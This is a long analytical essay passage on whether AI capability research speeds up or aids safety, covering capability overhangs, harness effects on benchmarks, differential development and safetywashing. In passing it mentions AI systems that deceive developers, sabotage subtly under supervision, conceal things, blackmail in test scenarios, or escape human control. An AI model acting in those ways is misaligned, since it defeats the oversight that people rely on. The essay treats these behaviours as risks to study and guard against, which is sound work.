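In OpenAI's early days, people there made the hardware version of this argument, saying that slower progress would mean building powerful AI when developers could scale it up more explosively. Christiano later said he thought this effect was real. He guessed that it outweighed everything the safety community would have achieved directly with the extra time if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier.

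He nevertheless thought the argument was wrong as a defence of OpenAI's work, and suspected that wishful thinking had made it popular there. When a reader asked how both could be true, he explained that acceleration had other, even larger harms, such as giving the safety community less time to grow. He added that an OpenAI focused on the long-term future should not release improved systems, and probably should not develop them.

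In a reply to Conjecture, he said that faster progress had probably been good on balance until around GPT-3 and harmful afterwards. But he thought it fairly likely that he would one day decide progress in 2023 had also been beneficial, because the really good safety work had not yet started. His view of the period before GPT-3 is hard to reconcile with his criticism of OpenAI's early reasoning, unless he thought the company had been right to speed up but for reasons that did not justify it.

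### Conjecture's reply and Byrnes's

Conjecture saw no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability, since both give the world more powerful AI sooner. It added that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, and that a technique that is harmless with GPT-3 might be dangerous with GPT-4. Once a technique is known, it argued, developers will build it into later models from the start. Conjecture therefore considered it reckless to extract everything from current techniques as soon as possible.

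A commenter who took Conjecture's side gave the extreme case in which an overhang is all that stands between the world and AGI, so closing it removes the last obstacle. The commenter thought closing an overhang was obviously good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early had no lasting effect on later progress. For example, a magic button might instantly complete half of the remaining research and then stop all research for as long as that half would have taken. That pause, which real research lacks, would give people years to study better systems without losing any time.

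Shah replied that nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was always good. Having less time for alignment is a harm and a smaller overhang is a benefit, so pointing to the harm does not settle the net effect. The commenter then made a weaker claim, that the benefit is usually much smaller than the harm. Asked why, the commenter cited the money and prestige that draw people to capability work. Those incentives are a good reason to distrust convenient arguments, but they don't show how large the benefit or the harm is.

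Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same extreme case. He wrote that his position would become stronger if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design. The most important task would then be to notice the overhang, slow down progress past GPT-4, and get the benefits from relatively safe systems. His plan depends on developers slowing down once they learn what their models can do. If they would use the discovery and keep scaling as fast as before, it is safer not to make the discovery, at least until somebody else is about to make it.

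Byrnes objects that the world already has far more computing power than AGI will need, so there will be a hardware overhang as soon as somebody works out the right algorithm. More chips would then change little. Using the chips for language models would not remove the overhang, because the owners could switch the chips to the new algorithm.

Byrnes also complained that the argument relies on guessing which obstacles will hold up progress in capabilities and safety, and in what order. The commenter under Soares's post had treated better neuroscience as making a later spurt more dangerous. Byrnes pointed out that someone who wanted the final stage to start early could just as well want better neuroscience now.

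### What better use of existing models adds

Evidence about unused abilities is easier to find. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, including prompts, tools and ways of choosing between several answers. For each technique, it estimates how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a calculator does as well as one trained with five times the computation but no calculator, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

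Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many tests. It needed no training but used about ten times as much computation per answer. Training a second model to pick the best of 100 solutions had a gain above 26 on a mathematics test. The extra training used about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but each answer then took about 200 times as much computation as before.

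Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and warn that inventors tend to report the tests on which their techniques do best. They also think they overestimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, because the largest model in the comparison had too little training for its size. The individual figures are therefore unreliable, but together they are strong evidence that models of the time could do much more than people were getting out of them.

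Extra training to draw out these abilities usually costs less than 1% of the original training run, so many organisations can afford it. This supports the premise that somebody will do it. According to Christiano, people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release, when the technique did not yet work very well.

There is less support for the premise that drawing out capabilities early leaves less to draw out later. Some techniques do seem to give a one-time gain, such as having a model answer many times and submitting the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques for the same task brings diminishing returns. But they found that larger models often benefit more than smaller ones. A technique found early still works on the next model, possibly better than on the last, and the next model may make new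 techniques possible. Christiano's comparison with low-hanging fruit fits a single model better than a series of improving ones.

Newer studies look at the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, controls what it remembers and checks its work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of harnesses having a large effect on performance. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, the same model scored 38.4% with a basic harness and 61.7% with the best one.

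Other studies find much smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. Exceptions included a harness that trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for models with public weights, the harness affected cost more than accuracy.

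Better models may need less help from a harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores for the older GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. High scores leave less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the smaller differences, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3% and 33.7% with two harnesses in *Beyond the Model* (2026), leaving most of the problems unsolved. The pattern may not hold for less clearly defined work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which stronger models gained less from a better harness when fixing specific faults, but more on open-ended software projects.

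These results fit the idea that investment uses up an overhang. Companies have put a lot of effort into coding harnesses, and switching between good ones now makes little difference on familiar tasks. Biology may have had more room for improvement because fewer people had worked on harnesses for it. If so, Christiano's half-day estimate is probably too high for coding agents today, since they are no longer neglected.

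### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting. The best Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

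Nobody retrained Astra between the two tests, but the 37-point difference is weak evidence of a large unused ability, because OpenAI was already using these features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves as well. Turning on two settings that OpenAI used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a similar effect.

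Most of the gap therefore reflects how ARC Prize measured the ability, not an ability that nobody had put to use. ARC Prize chose the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. Still, anyone who judged Astra by the lower score alone would have badly underestimated it, and a government that relied on such scores could be surprised by a product already on sale.

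The two scores also can't show how fast AI is improving, because they describe one model on one day. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the increase from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

That increase of 55 points counts against the claim that early use prevents jumps. OpenAI had already given Sol the better memory in its products, yet Astra was still a large advance. Scores on these games may exaggerate how sudden the advance was. ARC Prize says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so a modest gain in understanding could produce a large rise in the score. But the example still suggests that getting the most out of today's model does little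 to limit what a newly trained one can do.

### When early use lengthens the interval

Suppose better use of existing models lets people understand the basic shape of AGI a month sooner and brings superintelligence half a month closer, in line with Christiano's exchange rate. The interval between the two then grows by half a month. If it was originally a year long, the extra time is worth 0.03–0.06% of the future, using the commenter's value of 0.5–1% per doubling. Losing half a month before superintelligence does about 0.04 percentage points of harm at the illustrative rate of 0.92 points a year, so the gain and the harm roughly cancel out. If the interval was originally five years long, the gain falls to about 0.01% and the harm stays the same.

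If people already understand the basic shape of AGI, the interval shrinks by half a month instead. Christiano's argument can still hold, since he cares about how long people have very capable systems to study and respond to, and that period could grow even while the commenter's interval shrinks.

Drawing out a capability early is most likely to prevent a later jump when the work is in a neglected area, others would otherwise do it in a rush near the end, and further progress has to wait for something slow, such as new chip factories. The improvement also has to attract little new investment. ChatGPT shows how hard that is to arrange, since investment rose after it made the public aware of what language models could already do.

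If further progress requires a new idea and the hardware already exists, as Byrnes believes, finding that idea early just makes everything that follows happen sooner. A technique that developers can build into every later model also speeds up what follows, unless something else is limiting those models.

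## Choosing which capabilities come first

Developing a capability early can do good even if it doesn't prevent a later jump, provided it protects people against a danger that would otherwise arrive first. For example, a way to catch deceptive AI systems is most valuable before anyone builds a system that can fool its developers, just as a vaccine is most valuable before an outbreak. Differential technological development is based on this idea, which offers an argument for some capability research that does not depend on overhangs.

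### Bostrom's principle and what it assumes

Bostrom proposed the principle in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories, but they could influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order. He advised delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied to AI a version of the principle that gives special weight to technologies that raise or lower existential risk, including risks from nature.

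Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later adapted the principle for governments and research funders, who mostly try to make one technology at a time safer. They distinguish safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology (seat belts), from defensive technologies, which reduce the harm without modifying it (flood barriers), and from substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk (solar panels). The distinction matters because different people have to adopt each kind. A carmaker has to fit the seat belt, but a town can build a flood barrier without anyone else's cooperation, and people who would otherwise buy coal power have to choose solar panels instead.

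The principle works only if people can influence the order of development, foresee what each technology will do, and get the protective technologies adopted. Sandbrink and colleagues find that the first two are sometimes possible, but Nielsen gives reasons to doubt all three.

He thinks Bostrom too quickly dismissed bans as a way to influence the order, since an imperfect ban can still help. Public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to pursue. But it slowed the whole field, so engineers explored far fewer designs than they might have. This is decent evidence that people can delay technologies, but much weaker evidence that they can choose which comes first. Convergence Analysis, a research group, tentatively suggests that speeding up a good technology is often easier than blocking a bad one, because blocking provokes more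 resistance. Individual researchers can rarely block a technology, so their only option is usually to speed up good ones.

It is harder to tell in advance which technologies will be protective. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would make an American first strike more likely, even though it looked purely defensive, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, on the grounds that it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, although he finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence for protection. He recommends that several independent groups regularly assess each line of work.

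How readily developers adopt safety measures depends on who gets hurt without them. After three Comet airliners crashed in the aircraft's first year of service, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets, because passengers bore the danger and could see it. Nielsen argues that markets supply much less safety when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or falls on third parties. A chatbot that invents legal cases embarrasses the lawyer who paid for it, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But an AI system that escapes human control would mostly harm people who never bought it.

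### Why two units of alignment for one of capability is the wrong test

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, applied the principle to AI by recommending that progress on safety outpace progress on capability. That recommendation can easily lead to approving any project that advances alignment more than capability, which is the defence Soares kept hearing. But neither kind of progress has a natural unit. If a researcher halves the size of the alignment unit, a project that produced two units of alignment for one of capability now produces four for one, although the project hasn't changed.

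What matters is how much good each unit does. Let a be the amount by which one unit of alignment progress raises the chance of survival, and let c be the amount by which one unit of capability progress lowers it. The net effect of a two-for-one project is

2a − c.

If the unit of capability brings superintelligence one week closer, it raises risk by 0.018 percentage points at the illustrative rates used earlier, or by 0.095 points if AI risk is higher but falling faster.

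| Value of each unit of alignment (a) | Harm from the unit of capability (c) | Net effect of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 points | 0.018 points | +0.042 points |
| 0.005 points | 0.018 points | −0.008 points |
| 0.030 points | 0.095 points | −0.035 points |

The ratio is two to one in every row. A unit of alignment might be worth as little as 0.005 points because others would soon have done the same work, or because developers are unlikely to use the result.

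A ratio is the right test in one special case. Suppose that superintelligence arrives after a fixed amount of capability progress, and that all units of alignment progress are interchangeable. If the two fields normally produce ten units of capability for each unit of alignment, then an extra unit of capability brings superintelligence forward by the time others would have taken to produce 0.1 units of alignment. The project adds two units of alignment and loses 0.1. On these assumptions, any project that produces more than one unit of alignment for every ten of capability does good, which makes the defence look very strong.

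Soares would reject the assumption that the units are interchangeable, because extra parallelizable work does not replace lost serial work. So the disagreement is about which kinds of alignment progress the project adds and which it displaces, and a ratio does not show that.

### Keeping side effects small

A researcher who cannot estimate a or c can try to keep the project's side effect on capability, its capability externality, close to zero. If they succeed, the project does good on any valuation that gives its safety benefit some worth. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommended this as the more cautious option in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, but their basic request was only that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and general capability.

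Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers measure how far a method advances its safety goal, then measure its effect on standard tests of general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. Their example was anomaly detection, which aims to make a model flag inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy. They thought capability progress had mixed effects on safety, rather than being bad in itself, and that plenty of people were already working on it, so safety researchers should do work that would not otherwise happen.

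Tests of this kind miss some side effects. The evaluations that apparently inspired AutoGPT would have passed easily, since testing GPT-4 did not improve its scores. A method can also make a product reliable enough to attract investment without changing any score. Applied strictly, the tests would also exclude projects like the one in the first row of the table, which do more good than harm despite a real capability gain. They seem a sensible default for researchers choosing among equally promising projects, but a poor reason to abandon an important one.

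### How closely safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used a standard statistical method to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

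| Benchmark (higher scores are safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −67% |
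| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and describe the result as safety progress. This is called "safetywashing." Small changes in measurement greatly changed the correlation. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20.1% correlation.

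These correlations compare different models, so they do not measure capability externalities, which are the effects of applying a method to one model. Anomaly detection, for example, usually improves with accuracy, but researchers can also improve it separately. A high correlation does suggest that the problem will shrink as models improve, whether or not safety researchers work on it. In terms of the earlier formula, this is more a reason to think that a may be small than that c is large. Ren and colleagues similarly advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves.

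Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or mistakenly refuse harmless ones, did measure something distinct. But safety tests meant to measure the same thing often disagreed, and whether they used another AI model as the judge was a better predictor of agreement than their subject was. Scores that change with the choice of judge are weak evidence for claims about side effects.

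Safety may be easier to separate from capability in AI agents, which act instead of just answering. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. General knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second figure weakened to −0.16 when they included more models. Mistral-Large and Amazon's Nova-Lite had similar scores on a hard science test, but scored 0.24 and 0.76 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, where higher is safer. The samples are small, and the harmful-task test counts an agent that tries and fails as safe. Still, the differences between similarly capable models suggest that developers' choices affect safety a good deal, and that research could improve conduct without improving ability.

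### Whether alignment needs more capable systems

The main objection to keeping side effects small is that alignment researchers need capable systems to study. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, a 2022 post, makes this case from experience. Its author gave up working on AI strategy because every conclusion depended on guesses about what AGI would look like. The post also points out that language models had given people something concrete to study. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave confident, made-up answers to questions it could not answer correctly. This behavior is related to deception, though more primitive, and even engineers with no interest in safety had reason to fix it.

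One respondent compared AI research to designing engines. Engineers learn very little from finding that a new design works better than expected, and far more from opening the engine and putting sensors all over it. The respondent said that most capability research never does the equivalent of opening the engine. The post's author answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine before it exists.

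Another reader compared ten years of work on the problem, with only the last two spent on the kind of system that will become AGI, to six years spent entirely on that kind. If a year of work on the wrong kind is worth a fraction q of a year on the right kind, the ten-year option is worth 8q + 2 and the six-year option is worth 6. The two are equal when q is one half, so the ten-year option is better only if more than half the value of the early work carries over.

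A low q doesn't mean that safety researchers should build the systems themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that the rest of the field would supply them, and that many important safety problems did not need them. Their argument has become more persuasive as companies spend more on AI. Nielsen accepts that better systems help companies make progress on alignment as people usually define it, but worries that building them will also lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

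The argument is also stronger for some capabilities than for others. A researcher who wants to study deception needs a model that can deceive, but not one that can work unsupervised for a week or design its own successor.

### Restricting some capabilities and speeding up others

The 2022 commenter was interested in this kind of choice among capabilities. The most developed proposal for how to make it is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, published by Forethought. Many plans for an international AI project would give it a monopoly on all training above some amount of computation. MacAskill thinks such a monopoly would hold back the most useful AI along with the most dangerous.

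He would restrict a training run only if it is very large and aims at a system that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or help create something like an engineered pathogen. The automation of AI research worries him most, because it could turn a system that people can easily control into one they can't control, faster than they can respond. Companies might need permission for large runs, or the law might forbid the dangerous systems. Since only a handful of companies can afford such runs, inspectors could test the models at intervals during training or work inside the companies.

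At the same time, governments would encourage AI that helps people deal with rapid change. MacAskill lists AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and teaching decision-makers quickly. Governments could fund these through grants, prizes or promises to buy a system that meets a set standard. He hopes countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could still use most kinds of advanced AI. Some tools would be worth sharing with a rival, since both sides gain from a system that finds treaties they would both sign.

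MacAskill presents this as unfinished work that could fail if the restrictions missed a dangerous capability, or if other people modified a permitted model to add a forbidden one. A reader asked how the restrictions would define AI research. This seems the most serious difficulty, because much AI research is programming, and companies sell programming ability to ordinary customers. MacAskill observes that financial fraud is illegal even though no law describes every case of it, but honest banks don't need to commit fraud to offer their main services.

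Companies are also heading in the opposite direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automation may not help all research equally, and one forecaster tried to predict which areas it will speed up tenfold first. The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how much they depend on computing power. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Software for AI agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. But testing for dangerous abilities scored 5.93, above improvements to the first stage of training, which need a lot of computing power.

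The forecaster spent about a week on this and combined personal judgements with ratings from chatbots, so the exact figures mean little. But they show that capability research's advantage depends almost entirely on having results that are easy to check. Without the factor for clear feedback, the averages would be 6.0 and 5.9. A critic thought the forecast overlooked a growing problem for capability researchers, who will have to test systems on tasks that take weeks or months, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours.

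If the order in which capabilities arrive depends on clear feedback, safety researchers could change it by turning vague problems into ones with reliable scores, like the ones Chen and colleagues' automated researchers had for the faults they studied. Companies could also change the order without changing any technology. The forecaster suggests that a company might use each new model only for safety research for a month before giving it to capability researchers.

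*The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that choosing which capabilities to develop first becomes more important as AI takes over building things. What people build now depends largely on how difficult it is. Once most projects are easy, people will have to choose them by their value, and it may matter a lot whether interpretability comes before capabilities, or methods of steering AI before autonomy. The essay adds that career incentives still reward visible progress on established measures, so researchers who prepare for that choice may get little credit.

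### Three hard cases

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, appears on most lists of protective work. It brings forward the ability to trace a model's behaviour to its causes, which helps engineers as well as safety testers. The engine comparison is the best argument for interpretability, but it also implies that the research will help make models more capable, since engineers put sensors in engines partly to build better ones.

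Nobody seems to have measured that side effect well. Ren and colleagues left this area out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Narrow tools, such as a detector for deliberate lies, probably help testers much more than engineers. A general theory of how neural networks work would help both far more, so the most ambitious interpretability research is also the most likely to bring AGI closer. Interpretability protects people only if developers use it and act on what they find.

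Safety researchers need methods for supervising models that are better than people at a task, so that they can catch subtle sabotage. But companies need the same methods to go on training models for harder tasks, so critics describe this research as capability work done early.

Ren and colleagues support the critics with correlations between capability and scores on two question sets used in oversight experiments, 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns the questions rather than the oversight methods. An experimenter could keep the model fixed and test whether a method helps a non-expert get true answers from it.

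The effect of a better supervision method depends on what companies would do without it. If they would be unable to train stronger models, the method brings superintelligence closer. If they would train them anyway with flawed feedback, the method makes those models safer without hastening them much. The second case seems more likely to me for the near future, because companies that can sell a model that only appears to give good answers have some reason to carry on. Companies will also pay for any method that improves accuracy, so safety researchers are most useful on problems with less commercial value, such as catching a model that is accurate about everything except what it conceals.

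AI forecasting tools come first on MacAskill's list. If they work, governments learn earlier which capabilities are coming and what different policies would do. Forecasting is mostly a defensive technology, so it can help people even if AI companies ignore it. It also offers clear feedback because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, though this takes ten years for a forecast about the next decade.

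Investors, armed forces and AI companies would gain from good forecasts too. A credible prediction that AGI is three years away could persuade a government to prepare, or to race. Predicting the consequences of actions is a large part of planning, so a model that has become much better at forecasting in general may also be better at pursuing goals of its own. Building a forecasting service on existing models creates little of this second danger, but training a more capable general model is ordinary capability research, even if forecasting is one of its stated uses. Of the three, forecasting built on existing models looks the safest to speed up, but its value depends on whether decision-makers listen to the forecasts.

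### When timing outweighs direction

Convergence Analysis points out that work can improve the order of development and still be a mistake if it does enough harm in other ways. For capability research, the main other harm is leaving less time before advanced AI arrives.

When an advance speeds up everything, its effect on timing is decisive. Suppose a method halves the computation needed to train any model. The computation used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the method is worth at most six months of that growth. If it brings a protective technology and a dangerous one forward by the same six months, the gap between them stays the same, but people have half a year less before both arrive. At the illustrative rate of 0.92 percentage points a year, or about 0.018 a week, that lowers the chance of survival by 0.46 points, and no improvement in the order of arrival offsets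 the loss.

An advance that speeds up all research shrinks the gap between the arrival of a protective technology and a dangerous one. If the protective technology is two years away and the dangerous one three, speeding up all the remaining work by 10% cuts the gap from 12 months to just under 11.

For ordinary projects in small fields, the direction of the research usually matters more than its effect on timelines. In the square-root model, a year of one person's work moves a field of 10,000 people forward by 26 minutes and a field of 100 people forward by 1.8 days. So even if a researcher's year in a small protective field helped capability research as much as a year of full-time capability work, the protective technology would gain 1.8 days and the dangerous one 26 minutes. If only 500 people work on the problems that really hold AGI up, the dangerous technology would gain almost nine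 hours, which is still much less than 1.8 days. The trade is bad only if an extra day of lead over the dangerous technology is worth a small fraction of a day of general delay.

Speeding up a protective tool can be worth little if the tool will arrive too late anyway. Suppose a tool is due a year after the danger it guards against, and a project brings the tool forward by six weeks and the danger by one. The tool still arrives 47 weeks late. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that protective technologies can help even when a harmful one has already spread widely. For misuse or accidents that people survive, five fewer weeks without protection is a real gain. But if the danger is a single event that ends human control, the shorter gap is worth nothing, and the project's only effect is to bring that event a week closer.

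Automating research weakens the case for choosing which capabilities come first. If AI systems do all research ten times as fast, a protective technology's one-year lead shrinks to about five weeks, while regulators and companies may need nearly as long as before to put it to use.

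## How research choices change developers' attitudes

Protective technology works only if AI companies use it, which depends on what the people who run them believe and what they are willing to give up. The commenter who asked Soares for numbers thought an action could matter more by changing developers' attitudes than by affecting AI timelines, but did not explain how research would change anyone's mind. Research could do so in several ways, and each can also backfire.

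### Beliefs, costs and trust

How much developers trust the people who warn them matters, as do their beliefs about the risks and what they will give up because of those risks. A chief executive who would delay any product she thought dangerous might still ignore all warnings because she thinks the people giving them are cranks.

A change in attitude reduces risk only if somebody then decides differently. Suppose a company's leaders are considering whether to hold back a model for six months. Let p be the probability they give to a catastrophe if they release it on schedule, r the proportion of that risk the delay would remove, w the amount they would pay to avoid a certain catastrophe, and c the cost of the delay. They will wait if

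p × r × w > c.

Suppose a delay costs $5 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, and a developer's leaders would pay $1 trillion to avoid a certain catastrophe. They wait if they think the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why surveys of leaders' concern can mislead. A rise in their estimate from 1% to 4% makes them four times as worried but doesn't change the release date, while a smaller rise from 4% to 6% delays the release.

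The leaders' trust in a researcher determines how much her warning changes p. Suppose p starts at 4% and she tells them the model is dangerous. If they think she is twice as likely to say so when the danger is real as when it isn't, p rises to 7.7% by Bayes' rule, and they wait. But p stays at 4% if they think she would say so whether or not the danger is real.

Research can also change decisions without changing anyone's beliefs, by making precautions cheaper. One commenter in a discussion about slowing down AI thought companies could be much more restrained without giving up their products, and that they mostly lacked good safety ideas and people to carry them out. If that is right, cutting the cost of a precaution from $5 billion to $3 billion does as much as persuading leaders who put the risk at 4% that it is nearly 7%.

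### The argument against staying out

The 2023 essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that when people who worry about AI avoid researching it, they damage developers' attitudes. Its title mocks researchers who hold back useful work for fear of speeding AI up. The essay distinguishes individual withdrawal from government limits, which bind everybody, and from agreements between companies. Only people who already worry about AI withdraw individually, so the field carries on with fewer people who care.

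Some people withdraw from capability research. Others keep alignment results private or avoid topics that might help capabilities, and some won't invest in AI companies or build applications on their models. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. The essay quotes a later admission that the institute had been too cautious. People there had feared, without enough evidence, that their way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work.

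The author expects withdrawal to leave AI companies with less cautious staff who hire fewer alignment researchers and ignore their results. Governments would also be less likely to impose a pause, because they listen to AI experts, and the remaining experts would tell them there was no problem. The author's evidence is the 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, which calls reducing that risk "a global priority". Its list of signatories began with famous AI researchers rather than Yudkowsky.

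The essay doesn't estimate how much AGI would be delayed if worried researchers stayed out of the field. In the square-root model used earlier, if 100 average researchers stay out of a field of 10,000 for a year, AGI comes just under two days later. That fits the essay's claim that the delay is small, at least for average researchers. But nobody has estimated how much 100 extra worried researchers would change what companies do, so the two effects can't be compared numerically.

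Byrnes replied that most of these downsides were real, but he wanted people to weigh them case by case. He also described a kind of secrecy with little downside. If an idea is necessary for AGI, somebody else will eventually publish it, so a safety researcher who thinks of it first can keep quiet until then and afterwards discuss the safety work that depends on it.

The author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce risk. Byrnes called this a really bad plan, since some choices shorten timelines a lot for a tiny safety benefit, and someone who refuses to think about timelines will not notice them. Byrnes's argument is stronger. The author also suggested that fear makes people take vague harms seriously and dismiss vague benefits. That may be true, but someone who wants a job at an AI company is tempted to do the opposite.

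### Joining a company and being changed by it

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 20% of whom worry about catastrophic risk, and it hires 50 more. If the new hires resemble the existing staff, the worried share stays at 20%. If all 50 are worried, it rises to 23.8%. If half of them later lose their concern, it falls to 21.4%. It falls below 20% only if more than 40 of the 50 lose their concern.

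A rise from 20% to 24% may make a large difference if the company cannot train its next model without people who might leave, but it makes none if one executive makes every decision and ignores the staff. The calculation also omits the loss outside the company, where people who change their minds stop warning the public or advising regulators.

There is little evidence on how many people change their minds. One participant in a discussion about conflicts of interest recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, then slowly more cynical again after leaving. Byrnes suggested that anyone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should regularly ask whether they are really doing so, and whether colleagues are pressuring them into views they would not endorse. These are good questions, but they are hard to answer accurately for someone whose views have already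 drifted.

In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research asked current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic why they had stayed or left. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

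These people have evidently not adopted the view that AI is safe. But Palisade found them through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Someone who joined a company worried and then stopped worrying would be unlikely to appear in the sample. Interviews about beliefs would also miss people who keep the same estimate of risk but become less willing to act on it.

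### Who gets a hearing

The essay's author thought that governments and the public take AI risk seriously because people who advanced AI do. A critic in the thread replied that independence matters more. The critic thought that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent professors who warn about AI, are credible largely because no leading laboratory employs them. The critic added that the field would look much less trustworthy if almost everyone who discussed the danger worked for a company building AGI.

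The author pointed out that Russell and Bengio made their names by publishing AI research, and argued that if students worried about AI risk now avoid such research, the next generation of AI professors will be people who aren't worried. The critic accepted that this could happen but thought it would take decades, longer than the time remaining. The author thought this estimate was too long, because OpenAI began in 2015 and had raised the profile of AI risk by 2022.

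Technical achievements show that a person understands AI, and independence shows that they have no financial reason to play down the danger. Russell and Bengio have both, so their example supports building a technical reputation outside the leading companies more than it supports joining one. It also offers little evidence about research that few people notice. A student who publishes a minor improvement to a training method contributes to capabilities without gaining a reputation like Bengio's.

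Another reader gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an opposite example. It was one of the first organisations to work on AI safety but no longer led the discussion. The reader thought this was partly because it had published little of importance in AI since the mid-2010s. Somebody else objected to treating expert opinion as fixed, arguing that if many able people decide they shouldn't advance AI capabilities, that changes what experts believe, and that these people can gain standing in other careers.

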